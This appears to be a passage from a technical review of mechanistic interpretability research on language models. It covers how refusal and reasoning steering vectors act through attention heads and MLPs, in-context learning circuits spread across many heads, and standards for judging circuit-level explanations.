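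The vectors may also be more alike than their cosine similarities suggest. In Gemma, the researchers set 84% of the difference-of-means vector's coordinates to zero, keeping those with the largest average gradients, and the model still answered only 0.5% of harmless prompts. When they zeroed the same number of random coordinates instead, it answered 87.5%. The coordinates they kept overlapped across the three vectors more than expected by chance. But the gradients depend heavily on the later layers, which are the same for all three vectors, and this weakens the overlap as evidence that the vectors are alike.

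### What an attention head does with the vector

An attention head can respond to a steering vector by changing where it attends or what it copies. The effect on copying is easy to derive. Before a head reads the residual stream, these models divide the vector at each position $j$ by its root mean square, $\rho_j$, and multiply its coordinates by learned weights $\gamma$. With $\alpha s$ added at every position, the head's output at position $i$ is

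$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \frac{\gamma \odot (h_j + \alpha s)}{\rho_j} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\rho_j}\, W_O W_V(\gamma \odot h_j) \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\rho_j}\Big)\, W_O W_V(\gamma \odot s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The last term is the vector's direct contribution. Its direction, $W_O W_V(\gamma \odot s)$, depends only on the head's weights and the steering vector. Cheng and colleagues call it the steering value vector.

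The attention pattern affects only the size of this term. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, the steering value vector is $(2, -1)$, and the head can attend to two positions. If both have $\rho_j = 1$, the head adds $(2, -1)$ however it divides its attention, because attention weights sum to 1. If the second position instead has $\rho_j = 2$, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scale the vector by 0.95, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 scale it by 0.6.

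Because the steering value vector does not depend on the prompt, the researchers could compute it for each head and convert it to logits to see which words it promotes. One of the trained vectors in Gemma gave meaningless tokens when converted directly, but after passing through head 16.1 it promoted words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Head 17.6 instead lowered the logits of words related to harm. These results are suggestive, but the full lists also contain many unrelated tokens, and a head's output can affect later layers in ways other than promoting words.

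### Freezing attention patterns and values

The derivation doesn't show how much each kind of response matters, so Cheng and colleagues blocked each in turn. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the model without steering before generating each token, saved its attention weights at every layer, and used those weights in the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the steering vector only from the inputs to the heads' value matrices, or only from the inputs to the MLPs.

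The first three numeric columns show how many harmless prompts the steered model answered, so a higher number means steering worked less well. The last column shows the average loss in steering performance across three models and both test sets.

| Blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 3% | 2% | – |
| Changes in attention patterns | 3% | 14% | 7% | 8.83 |
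| Changes in values | 57% | 99% | 49% | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on values | 35% | 89% | 19% | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% | 45.17 |

The vector therefore acts on attention mainly through the OV circuit. However, the researchers identified refusals of harmless prompts by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so a damaged model that produced nonsense would count as having answered. This could inflate the larger figures but doesn't affect the main finding that freezing the attention patterns did little harm.

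Adding the same vector everywhere also makes it harder to change where a head attends. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, the steered attention score is

$$(x_i + s)^\top W_{QK}(x_j + s) = x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}s + s^\top W_{QK}x_j + s^\top W_{QK}s .$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source position $j$, so the softmax cancels them. Only the third term can change the attention pattern directly. The cancellation is not exact in these models, but the algebra suggests that the result may depend on steering every token.

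Attention patterns do matter when the vector is injected at a single position, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments on whether models can locate an injected concept. The vector can then affect the last token only if some head attends to a position that carries its effect. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word but forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. The label of that different word became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

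The largest gap in the refusal study is what the MLPs do with the vector. About half of the strongest edges in each circuit lead into an MLP (50% in Gemma, 53% in Llama and 56% in Qwen), compared with 16–32% that lead into attention values. Blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs did about as much damage as blocking its direct effect on the values. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which neurons respond or what they compute. Transcoders offer one way to find out. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, attribution graphs for an injected "bread" vector show food-related features and more general ones feeding into the evidence carriers, which converge on the highest-ranked gate.

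### Reasoning vectors in the last two layers

Adding a vector at a later layer leaves fewer components that could read it, and so fewer to examine. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, first released in 2025, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that improves a model's mathematics without changing its weights. They trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

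A vector added after the last layer can only change the logits. In Qwen, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the improvement from training the whole model. It mainly made the response more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75% of the vector's improvement. In Llama, the vector mostly promoted "Step" as the first word, and the effect was smaller.

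A vector added one layer earlier can also act through that layer's attention heads and MLP. Sinii and colleagues tested these routes by adding the vector at different points within the layer. When they added it after attention, so that it reached only the MLP and the unembedding, it kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference. In Qwen, adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain, but no single head did so in Llama.

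These results match the refusal study's findings about attention patterns but show a larger role for the MLP. They also show that which components read a vector depends on the layer where it is added. Vectors from most layers shifted the final activations in similar directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.75), but the last-layer vector shifted them in a much less similar direction (about 0.21).

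### Is it the circuit the model normally uses?

The main objection to all this work is that a circuit found in a steered run may not be the one the model uses without steering. A mild example is a vector that improves a model's mathematics by making it begin with "To". Few people would call that vector a representation of reasoning.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a general version of the objection. A model can receive only countably many prompts, so the activations it can naturally produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost surely doesn't produce another. Even if someone chooses a vector to reach a particular natural activation, the two runs almost surely diverge at the next token. But the proof concerns exact equality, so it also applies to vectors too small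 to have any effect. It doesn't show how far a steered activation is from a natural one, or whether the difference matters to later layers.

Steering also differs from prompting in how its strength varies across tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that adding a vector at the same strength to every token poorly approximates the effect of an instruction, and instead fits a strength for each token to match the activations that prompting produces.

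When a model refuses a harmful request without steering, it must first recognise the harm, and Chu and colleagues found heads that attend more to a word when it is harmful. Adding the refusal vector skips this step, so the finding that attention patterns hardly matter applies to what happens after the vector is present and should not be extended to refusal as a whole. Cheng and colleagues compared steered runs only with unsteered runs on the same text, so they did not test whether their circuits also carry the model's own refusals. One could test this by running a harmful prompt without steering and replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from a harmless prompt.

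### Testing whether steering recreates a natural state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a case where the correct result of an edit is known. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves in a small puzzle and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the token for that bit, within a 16-dimensional subspace, so that it represented the opposite value, and left the written text unchanged.

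If later components read the bit, the model should apply the next move to the edited value. It did so on 80% of examples in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. Changing the next move changed the answer accordingly, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer. In the first version, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, which shows fairly precisely where the bit is read. In the second version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, though blocking four connections together removed 69%.

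Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors on prompts with shuffled examples. They paired each prompt with a version that had correct examples, so they could compare the function vector with the natural change in activation between the two. They tested Qwen on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama on translating English to Spanish, with 64 prompts per task. The scores below measure how much an intervention at the last token shifts the log probability towards the right answer. A score of 1 is the effect of patching in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

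| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, at the strength that worked best | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions at that strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The successful function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they did not work by recreating the natural activation at that layer. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length worked even better. Two were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the same task. The third was another task's function vector, so the effect in Qwen was not specific to the task. In Llama, only the task's own function vector had a large effect.

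These ratios partly reflect the choice of strength. The researchers multiplied the function vectors by 15 and 10, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs without scaling. The first row is also less surprising than it seems, because the model may not have moved information from the examples to the last token by the chosen layer (block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama). In that case, steering could still produce a natural state later in the network. Shih and colleagues tested this by subtracting the vector a few layers after adding it. The task-specific effect disappeared, which suggests that the vector had not quickly produced a state that could persist without it.

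The size problem is less serious for the refusal vector. At strength 1, it is as long as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the token where the researchers measured it. But they added it at every token, including many where the natural difference may be smaller or point in another direction.

### Matching a projection or a whole activation

A model's activation can also move along a steering direction without becoming the activation that steering would produce. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, encountered this while trying to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stop reasoning once it had the answer. They took the average activation after the model settled on the right answer, subtracted the average activation before that point, and called the difference the halt vector. Adding it at layer 18 shortened the model's reasoning.

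To get the model to do this without steering, they froze layers 19 to 27, which read the activation, and trained small changes to the earlier layers on 24 problems. One objective rewarded a larger projection onto the halt direction. The other trained the model to match the whole steered activation, $h + \alpha s$, so that everything outside that direction stayed at its original value.

| Training objective | Change in length of reasoning | Accuracy |
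|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.2% |
| Larger projection (strongest version) | +43% | 57.3% |
| Match the whole steered activation | −25% | 79.2% |

The second objective also shortened reasoning by 20–24% on five other sets of problems, with little change in accuracy. Replacing the halt vector with a random vector of the same length made reasoning 10% longer on the training problems, so the effect depends on the direction as well as the objective.

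Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute the first objective's failure to changes outside the halt direction, which the frozen layers also read. Models trained on the projection moved at least 5.2 units in other directions for each unit along the halt direction, compared with at most 3.7 for models trained to match the activation. Models with more of this drift tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.80). The drift mostly stayed within the model's normal range of variation, so the later layers were not receiving extremely unusual input.

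This explanation is plausible but unproven. As a control, the researchers rewarded a larger projection while penalising changes in other directions, but the penalty also suppressed almost all movement along the halt direction, so the test was inconclusive. They also studied only one model. The result is still a reason to be careful with projections, because two activations can have the same strength along a direction but different effects on the same later layers.

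## 2026: Circuits spread over many heads

Testing a circuit's heads one at a time works poorly when many heads each contribute a little. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example from Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. On questions where an image conflicted with general knowledge, ablating 21 heads together changed some of the model's answers. In 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one of the heads alone left the answer unchanged.

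Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a circuit spread over many attention heads and described most of its parts as groups of heads. They studied how a model learns to label sentences from examples in its prompt, mainly in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. They repeated many of the tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### One prompt, step by step

One of their examples labels "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" as "foo". After up to twelve such lines, each with an arrow between sentence and label, the prompt ends with "I would not go back to that place" and an arrow. The model should answer "bar". It can't have memorised what these labels mean, so it has to work that out from the examples:

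1. **Storing the examples.** The residual stream at each label already contains the label's identity. About twenty *writer* heads in layers 10–23 attend from the label to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class. The "bar" after the soup sentence now also carries the information that the sentence was negative.
2. **Classifying the query.** At the final arrow, heads 22.10 and 23.26 write the class of the new sentence.
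3. **Matching and copying.** About ninety *reader* heads in later layers use that class in their queries. They attend to labels stored with the same class and copy them to the final arrow.
4. **Answering.** *Copier* heads in the last six layers and the last MLPs turn much of this information into logits. About two dozen *brake* heads lower the logit of whichever label came last.

The readers work much like induction heads, except that they match a class instead of a token.

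Step 3 also depends on a gate. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. In that case, many heads attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If every label in the prompt is different, the readers attend mostly to the sink and copy little, but if a label repeats, a direction at the final arrow shifts their attention towards the labels.

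### Exchanging labels and changing sentences

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. They give it in nats (natural-log units), so adding 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They changed either the label or the sentence and patched the results into the original run, to separate what a label token stores about itself from what it stores about its sentence.

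| Change to the prompt | Full effect on margin | Patching eight readers' values | Patching eight readers' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The label's identity therefore reaches the answer through the readers' values, while the sentence's class affects their keys and so where they attend. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the experiment measures class rather than another property of the sentence.

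Patching the keys and values of the label tokens at every layer reproduced the full effect of swapping the labels. Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Narrower patches are therefore more informative, and patching only the label tokens' values in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of the effect.

They tested the connections by holding later parts of the model at their original values, as in path patching. Changing the class of the query lowered the margin by 1.33. Patching in only the outputs of heads 22.10 and 23.26 lowered it by 0.53. When they also held the queries of every attention head in layers 24–35 at their original values, the margin fell by only 0.04. The two heads therefore act almost entirely through later heads' queries, as step 3 requires.

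The readers' output reaches the logits by several routes. With rare-word labels such as "quil" and "zorp", changing the class of one example's sentence lowered the margin by 1.80, and patching the outputs of twenty readers accounted for 1.08 of this. Holding the inputs of attention heads in the last six layers fixed reduced the readers' effect from 1.08 to 0.81, and holding the MLPs' inputs fixed as well reduced it to 0.39. About a quarter of the effect therefore runs through the copiers, 39% through late MLPs and 36% directly to the logits. In Llama, holding the late layers fixed did not reduce the effect at all, so it does not seem to depend on the copiers.

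### Testing a direction inside the circuit

Gao and Gao found the gate direction $g$ by comparing prompts with repeated labels to otherwise identical prompts in which every label is different. The strength of $g$ at the final arrow was about +18 with repeated labels and −21 without.

Adding $g$ to a prompt without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.58 and lowered reader 29.11's attention to the sink from 0.91 to 0.37. Then removing $g$ from only the inputs to the twenty readers' queries reduced the rise to 0.43 and brought the attention back up to 0.51, while removing a random direction made no difference. This is good evidence that the readers, as a group, read $g$. But their reading accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's effect on the answer, and a further search did not find a specific route for the rest.

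The origin of $g$ is less certain. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeated labels, and ablating them lowered the strength of $g$ from +18.3 to −0.3. In a later experiment on new prompts, the same ablation lowered it only to about +13. Gao and Gao do not explain the difference. They consider the link from these heads to the model's answer established only in Qwen.

They also compared what one part of the circuit writes with what a whole group reads. For each reader $r$, let $\Delta k_r$ be the average difference between its keys for the two classes. The direction at the final arrow that makes the reader prefer one class is

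$$f_r = W_Q^\top \Delta k_r .$$

The subspace spanned by these directions contained 64% of the squared length of what heads 22.10 and 23.26 write, compared with 4% for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The two heads therefore write largely in directions that the readers can use, even though their output doesn't line up with any one reader. A similar test was less convincing for the gate. The subspace in which the readers compare labels with the sink contained only 10–11% of $g$, compared with 3.3% for a random subspace.

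A separate experiment suggests why models develop a gate. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. When the examples always predicted the right label, none of the six models developed a gate. But when prompts without repeated labels had an unpredictable answer, all four models that learned the task developed one.

### A law that failed on longer prompts

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention each reader pays to matching labels. Suppose a prompt has $N$ examples, $n$ of which match the query's class. If each matching label has attention score $L$ and each other label has score 0, the softmax gives the matching labels a total attention of

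$$m = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N-n) + R},$$

where $R$ stands for the sink and all other tokens. The formula is just the definition of softmax. What needs testing is whether $L$ and $R$ stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes.

They fitted these constants on prompts with 12 examples and between two and six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. With the same constants, it also predicted attention on prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

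On prompts with 18 examples, however, the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads. With invented constants $e^L = 2$ and $R = 50$, it gives 0.18 for 6 matching examples out of 12 and 0.23 for 9 out of 18. Head 29.11 actually put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among however many labels match, and Gao and Gao can't yet explain why. The formula can summarize results for prompts of one length, but it misses something about how the readers allocate attention.

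### Why does the circuit need so many heads?

Ablating 20 reader heads together lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating any one reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Ablating 24 brake heads together raised it by 1.39, compared with at most 0.13 for one brake and 0.22 for 24 random heads. Without the brakes, the model tended to choose the most recent label, because the readers attend more to later examples. In Llama, ablating any single head in the later layers changed the margin by at most 0.12, but ablating 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90.

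Gao and Gao's explanation is that individual heads can't write enough. They show that a head's direct contribution to the margin is at most

$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho},$$

where $m_i$ is the head's attention to the relevant labels, $\Delta v$ the difference between what the two labels store, $w$ the direction that separates the labels' logits, and $\rho$ the scale of the final residual stream. In Qwen, no head directly wrote more than 0.2 nats. A margin of 1.3 therefore needs at least seven heads, since 1.3/0.2 = 6.5. A change of 1.3 between two prompts needs at least four, because one head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads produced half of such a change and 46 produced 80%.

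The arithmetic is right, but the bound does little to explain why there are ninety readers. The 0.2 was measured in one trained model and is not a limit on what an attention head can do. In the small transformers that Gao and Gao trained, one or two readers were enough for margins near 10 nats. The bound also applies only to direct contributions, which come mostly from the copiers. The margin averaged 0.68, and attention in the last six layers directly contributed 0.66, while attention in layers 21–29, where most of the readers are, directly contributed 0.14.

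Weak output cannot be the only reason the work is spread over many readers, because amplifying a few of them does not replace the others. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 with rare-word labels. But ablating the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89, and multiplying the three readers' output by four recovered only about half of this loss. Multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers must supply something that these three do not. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work out.

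### Is the circuit complete?

To test the circuit as a whole, Gao and Gao kept 79 heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the final arrow with their outputs on another prompt that used the same labels. They later also kept 110 more heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". The table shows the resulting margins.

| Heads kept | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels such as "foo" |
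|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 selected | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 79 random (approximately) | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 189 selected | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| 189 random | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin, which is close to the figure for rare-word labels (59%) but above the one for symbols (49%). When they instead used averages from ordinary text as the replacement values, the selected heads did no better than randomly chosen ones.

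The 189 heads did better than the intact model because the heads left out mostly work against the right answer. This result shows that the 189 heads are sufficient, and Gao and Gao also take it as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But by Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, the larger circuit matches the model less closely, with the gap between them growing from 0.47 to 1.26 on rare-word labels. The test also left every position before the final arrow running normally, so it covers how the model reads the stored examples but not how it stores them.

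Gao and Gao don't claim that the circuit is minimal. No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model, so they tested groups of heads and the directions those groups read or write. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which knocks out other heads along with the one being tested, so some of the 189 heads may be unnecessary.

The roles of individual heads are also less certain than those of the groups. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, warns that ablation can show that a component is necessary without showing what information it carries. A stronger test moves the component's activation into a prompt that calls for a different answer. Gao and Gao ran this test on the main groups, but they assigned roles to many of the later additions by looking at where the heads attend.

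### A shared direction with different readers

A model's answer to one question can affect its answer to the next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured

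$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{No}),$$

where $\ell$ is the log odds that the model answers "Yes". The two conversations differ in a single token, so every difference in the model's computation starts there.

The difference between the residual streams at that token gave a direction for each question, and averaging these directions gave one shared direction for each model. Ablating the shared direction at every token across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model. Ablating a random direction instead left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. In two Qwen3 models, ablating the shared direction also reversed about a third or more of the answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction is not specific to earlier answers.

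To find the heads that carry the effect, Armstrong ranked them by attribution patching on half of the topics. On the other half, Armstrong replaced the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads in the "No" conversation with their outputs from the "Yes" conversation. The table gives the share of $\kappa$ that this reproduced in some of the models.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Base model |
|---|---|---|
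| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 107% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 69% | 134% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 106% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 124% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58% | – |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 40% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | – |

Ten heads accounted for the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28–40% of it in the two largest. Ten random heads never accounted for more than 10%. A share above 100% means that the remaining heads have the opposite effect.

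Size is only part of the explanation. Ten heads were also enough in all three base models, which have 4 to 7 billion parameters, and in a second instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Ten heads are also a smaller share of the larger models, falling from 3% of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.2% of the 5,120 in the 70B and 72B models. Even in the largest models, then, a few heads contribute far more than average. Armstrong does not report how many heads would account for the whole effect.

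A list of the heads behind a behaviour can also become wrong when the instructions change. In the second version of Qwen3-4B, Armstrong replaced a system prompt about answering a survey with one about being a helpful assistant. The same ten heads then carried −70% of the effect, so they opposed it. In five other models, the ten heads still carried 52–88%. An explanation based on those heads in Qwen3-4B would therefore have been wrong under the new prompt, although ablating the shared direction would still have been a reasonable way to reduce the effect.

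### Do circuits always spread as models grow?

Within the Qwen3 family, Gao and Gao found 70 reader heads in the 0.6B model, 48 at 1.7B, 89 at 4B and 103 at 8B. But they screened 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so the share of screened heads that were readers fell from 24% in the 0.6B model to 16% in the 8B model. The strongest reader's effect also fell, from 22% of the margin in the 0.6B model to 15% in the 8B model.

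In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that a model's type of attention matters more than its size. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until a model lost 80% of its performance. On repeated random sequences, this took 28 heads in Pythia-6.9B but only six in Qwen2.5-7B. On identifying indirect objects, it took three heads in Pythia and one in Qwen. In Qwen2.5, several heads share the same keys and values, which could concentrate a circuit in fewer places.

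The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two families also differ in their training. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts was in the first layer. Ablating it may damage processing that many tasks need, rather than a circuit specific to either task. Gao and Gao's three models also share keys and values, yet their circuits use many heads.

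Some circuits stay small. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in five models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time. The circuit it reports in Pythia 1B has three heads, whereas Venkatesh had to ablate 22 in Pythia-1.4B. These numbers therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as part of the circuit.

### Explanations that don't list heads

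When there are too many heads to describe one by one, researchers can still trace which tokens the information comes from. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model chose the option with the right name 67% of the time. They then blocked attention from each option's marker token to its name, in every head of four middle layers. This reduced the 67% to 16% and left accuracy on ordinary questions at 90%. Ablating the most important single head changed the 67% by only 9 percentage points. The experiment shows that information moves from the name to the marker token in these layers, but not what any of the heads involved computes.

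Researchers can also look for a subspace that many heads use. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extended Elhage and colleagues' weight-based measure of composition to all of a model's components. Combining these scores across heads gave a two-dimensional subspace in each model. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting this subspace removed 82–96% of the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. The result doesn't explain how the heads use the subspace, a limitation it shares with other direction-level findings.

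Another approach is to retrain the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared the attention connections in a retrained GPT-2 with the strongest ones in the original. Only about 5–10% matched, versus 2–5% for randomly paired heads. A simpler circuit found after retraining may therefore differ from the one in the original model.

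## What counts as a circuit-level explanation

Researchers use "circuit" for findings of very different strength. It can mean ten attention heads whose ablation weakens a behaviour, or a handful of neurons and weights whose computation a reader can follow from input to answer. A full circuit-level explanation identifies which components carry out a behaviour, how they connect and what each one computes. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

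| Claim | Evidence it needs | Inference that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A direction has a causal effect | Changing it changes the behaviour on new prompts, and random directions of the same size don't | The model normally uses this direction, and no other, for the behaviour |
| Certain components write or read it | Patching a writer changes the direction's strength; removing the direction from a reader's input changes what the reader does | The components form a connected circuit |
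| Specified paths connect them | Blocking a path removes the effect, and blocking comparable paths doesn't | No other path matters |
| Each part has a stated role | Interventions turn out as this role predicts and as rival roles don't | The parts together account for the behaviour |
| The whole reproduces the behaviour and predicts new cases | The circuit matches the model prompt by prompt, both intact and damaged, and its predictions hold on other kinds of input | It is the only correct explanation, or it holds for every input |

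Researchers don't have to establish these claims in order. Todd and colleagues started with heads and built a direction from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as recursive, because a later result can show that a head or a direction was the wrong thing to explain.

### From an effect to a role

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations shows only that it can be decoded there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but this doesn't establish that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

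Joshi and colleagues reserve a further level for counterfactual claims about a single prompt, such as "the model would have refused this request if that activation had been different". They consider such claims very hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for simple edits, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed. But it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed, and whether the edit corresponds to anything meaningful, such as the request being harmless.

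They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method justified. That share depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. The result is therefore better evidence of ambiguous writing than of wrong results.

An experiment on mice illustrates why paths need their own tests. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the motor cortex, with one half in each hemisphere, that becomes active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, it didn't recover by the end of the waiting period. Each half can evidently restore the other, which silencing only one could not have shown. Studying self-repair in language models likewise requires disabling components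 together as well as separately.

Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then working out what should change elsewhere in the network and what should stay the same. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) provides a useful control for claims about what information a component carries. To test whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on the same internal information as the answer, one patches a component's state from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. Almost any activation from another run might change the explanation, so the control is a second patch from a run with a different cue. If the first patch shifts the score by 0.30 and the second by 0.25 (invented numbers), only 0.05 of the effect depends on the cue.

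The last row of the table requires predictions as well as reproduction, because a circuit found on one dataset can fit that dataset's peculiarities. A prediction is more informative if other explanations do not imply it. Tang and colleagues' prediction about the hat in the wrong box is an example, since a model that tracked each box's contents separately would not make that mistake. Few circuits do well on every criterion. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

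### Where a computation happens and what it is

Localisation identifies the parts of a network that a behaviour depends on, while explanation describes what those parts compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as separate phases of research, and one can complete the first without starting the second.

A hypothetical model reads two digits and answers "yes" if their sum is even. Both digits feed into one MLP, which feeds into the output, and every other component does nothing. A circuit search returns three edges: first digit to MLP, second digit to MLP, and MLP to output. Keeping only these edges preserves the answer on all 100 pairs of digits, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. It is complete because nothing outside it affects the answer. Replacing the value carried by any one edge with its value from a random pair reduces accuracy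 to 50%, so the circuit is also minimal.

But we still don't know how the model does the task. The MLP might compute whether each digit is odd and compare the two results, or it might store a table of 100 answers. A model that does a different task, such as one that outputs which digit is larger, could have the same three edges.

We have to look inside the MLP to choose between the first two accounts. If the MLP represents whether the first digit is odd, we can patch that representation from another run into a run where the first digit is 7. A patch from a run where the first digit is 4 should reverse the answer whatever the second digit is, and a patch from a run where it is 3 should change nothing. A table with a separate entry for every pair of digits would contain no such representation.

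Researchers have automated localisation much further than explanation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 84 partly synthetic circuits with 163 descriptions of what individual components do. They had language-model agents propose a function for each component of a given circuit, test it by intervention and write an explanation. The agents produced useful explanations with all four language models tested, but reliably checking those explanations remained the main obstacle.

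This work is still necessary when circuits are made of finer units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are stable across inputs but overlap heavily between tasks, while circuits made of neurons are more specific to a task but vary between examples. Component circuits may therefore help little in explaining what distinguishes a task, and neuron circuits may not describe the task as a whole.

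### What faithfulness, completeness and minimality leave out

The usual tests may not show which of two explanations is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with two studies that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the same case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for shared standards, and report that a third study later found both accounts partly correct.

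Ayonrinde and Jaburi first set conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could fail. They then draw "explanatory virtues" from philosophy of science, which are properties that make one valid explanation more likely to be true than another.

Circuit explanations do fairly well on accuracy and testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that they mainly lack general laws and connections between circuits. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, give no special credit to an explanation that covers two related tasks, and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network is likely to contain.

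They give a formula for how well an explanation $E$ ties separate observations together:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)} .$$

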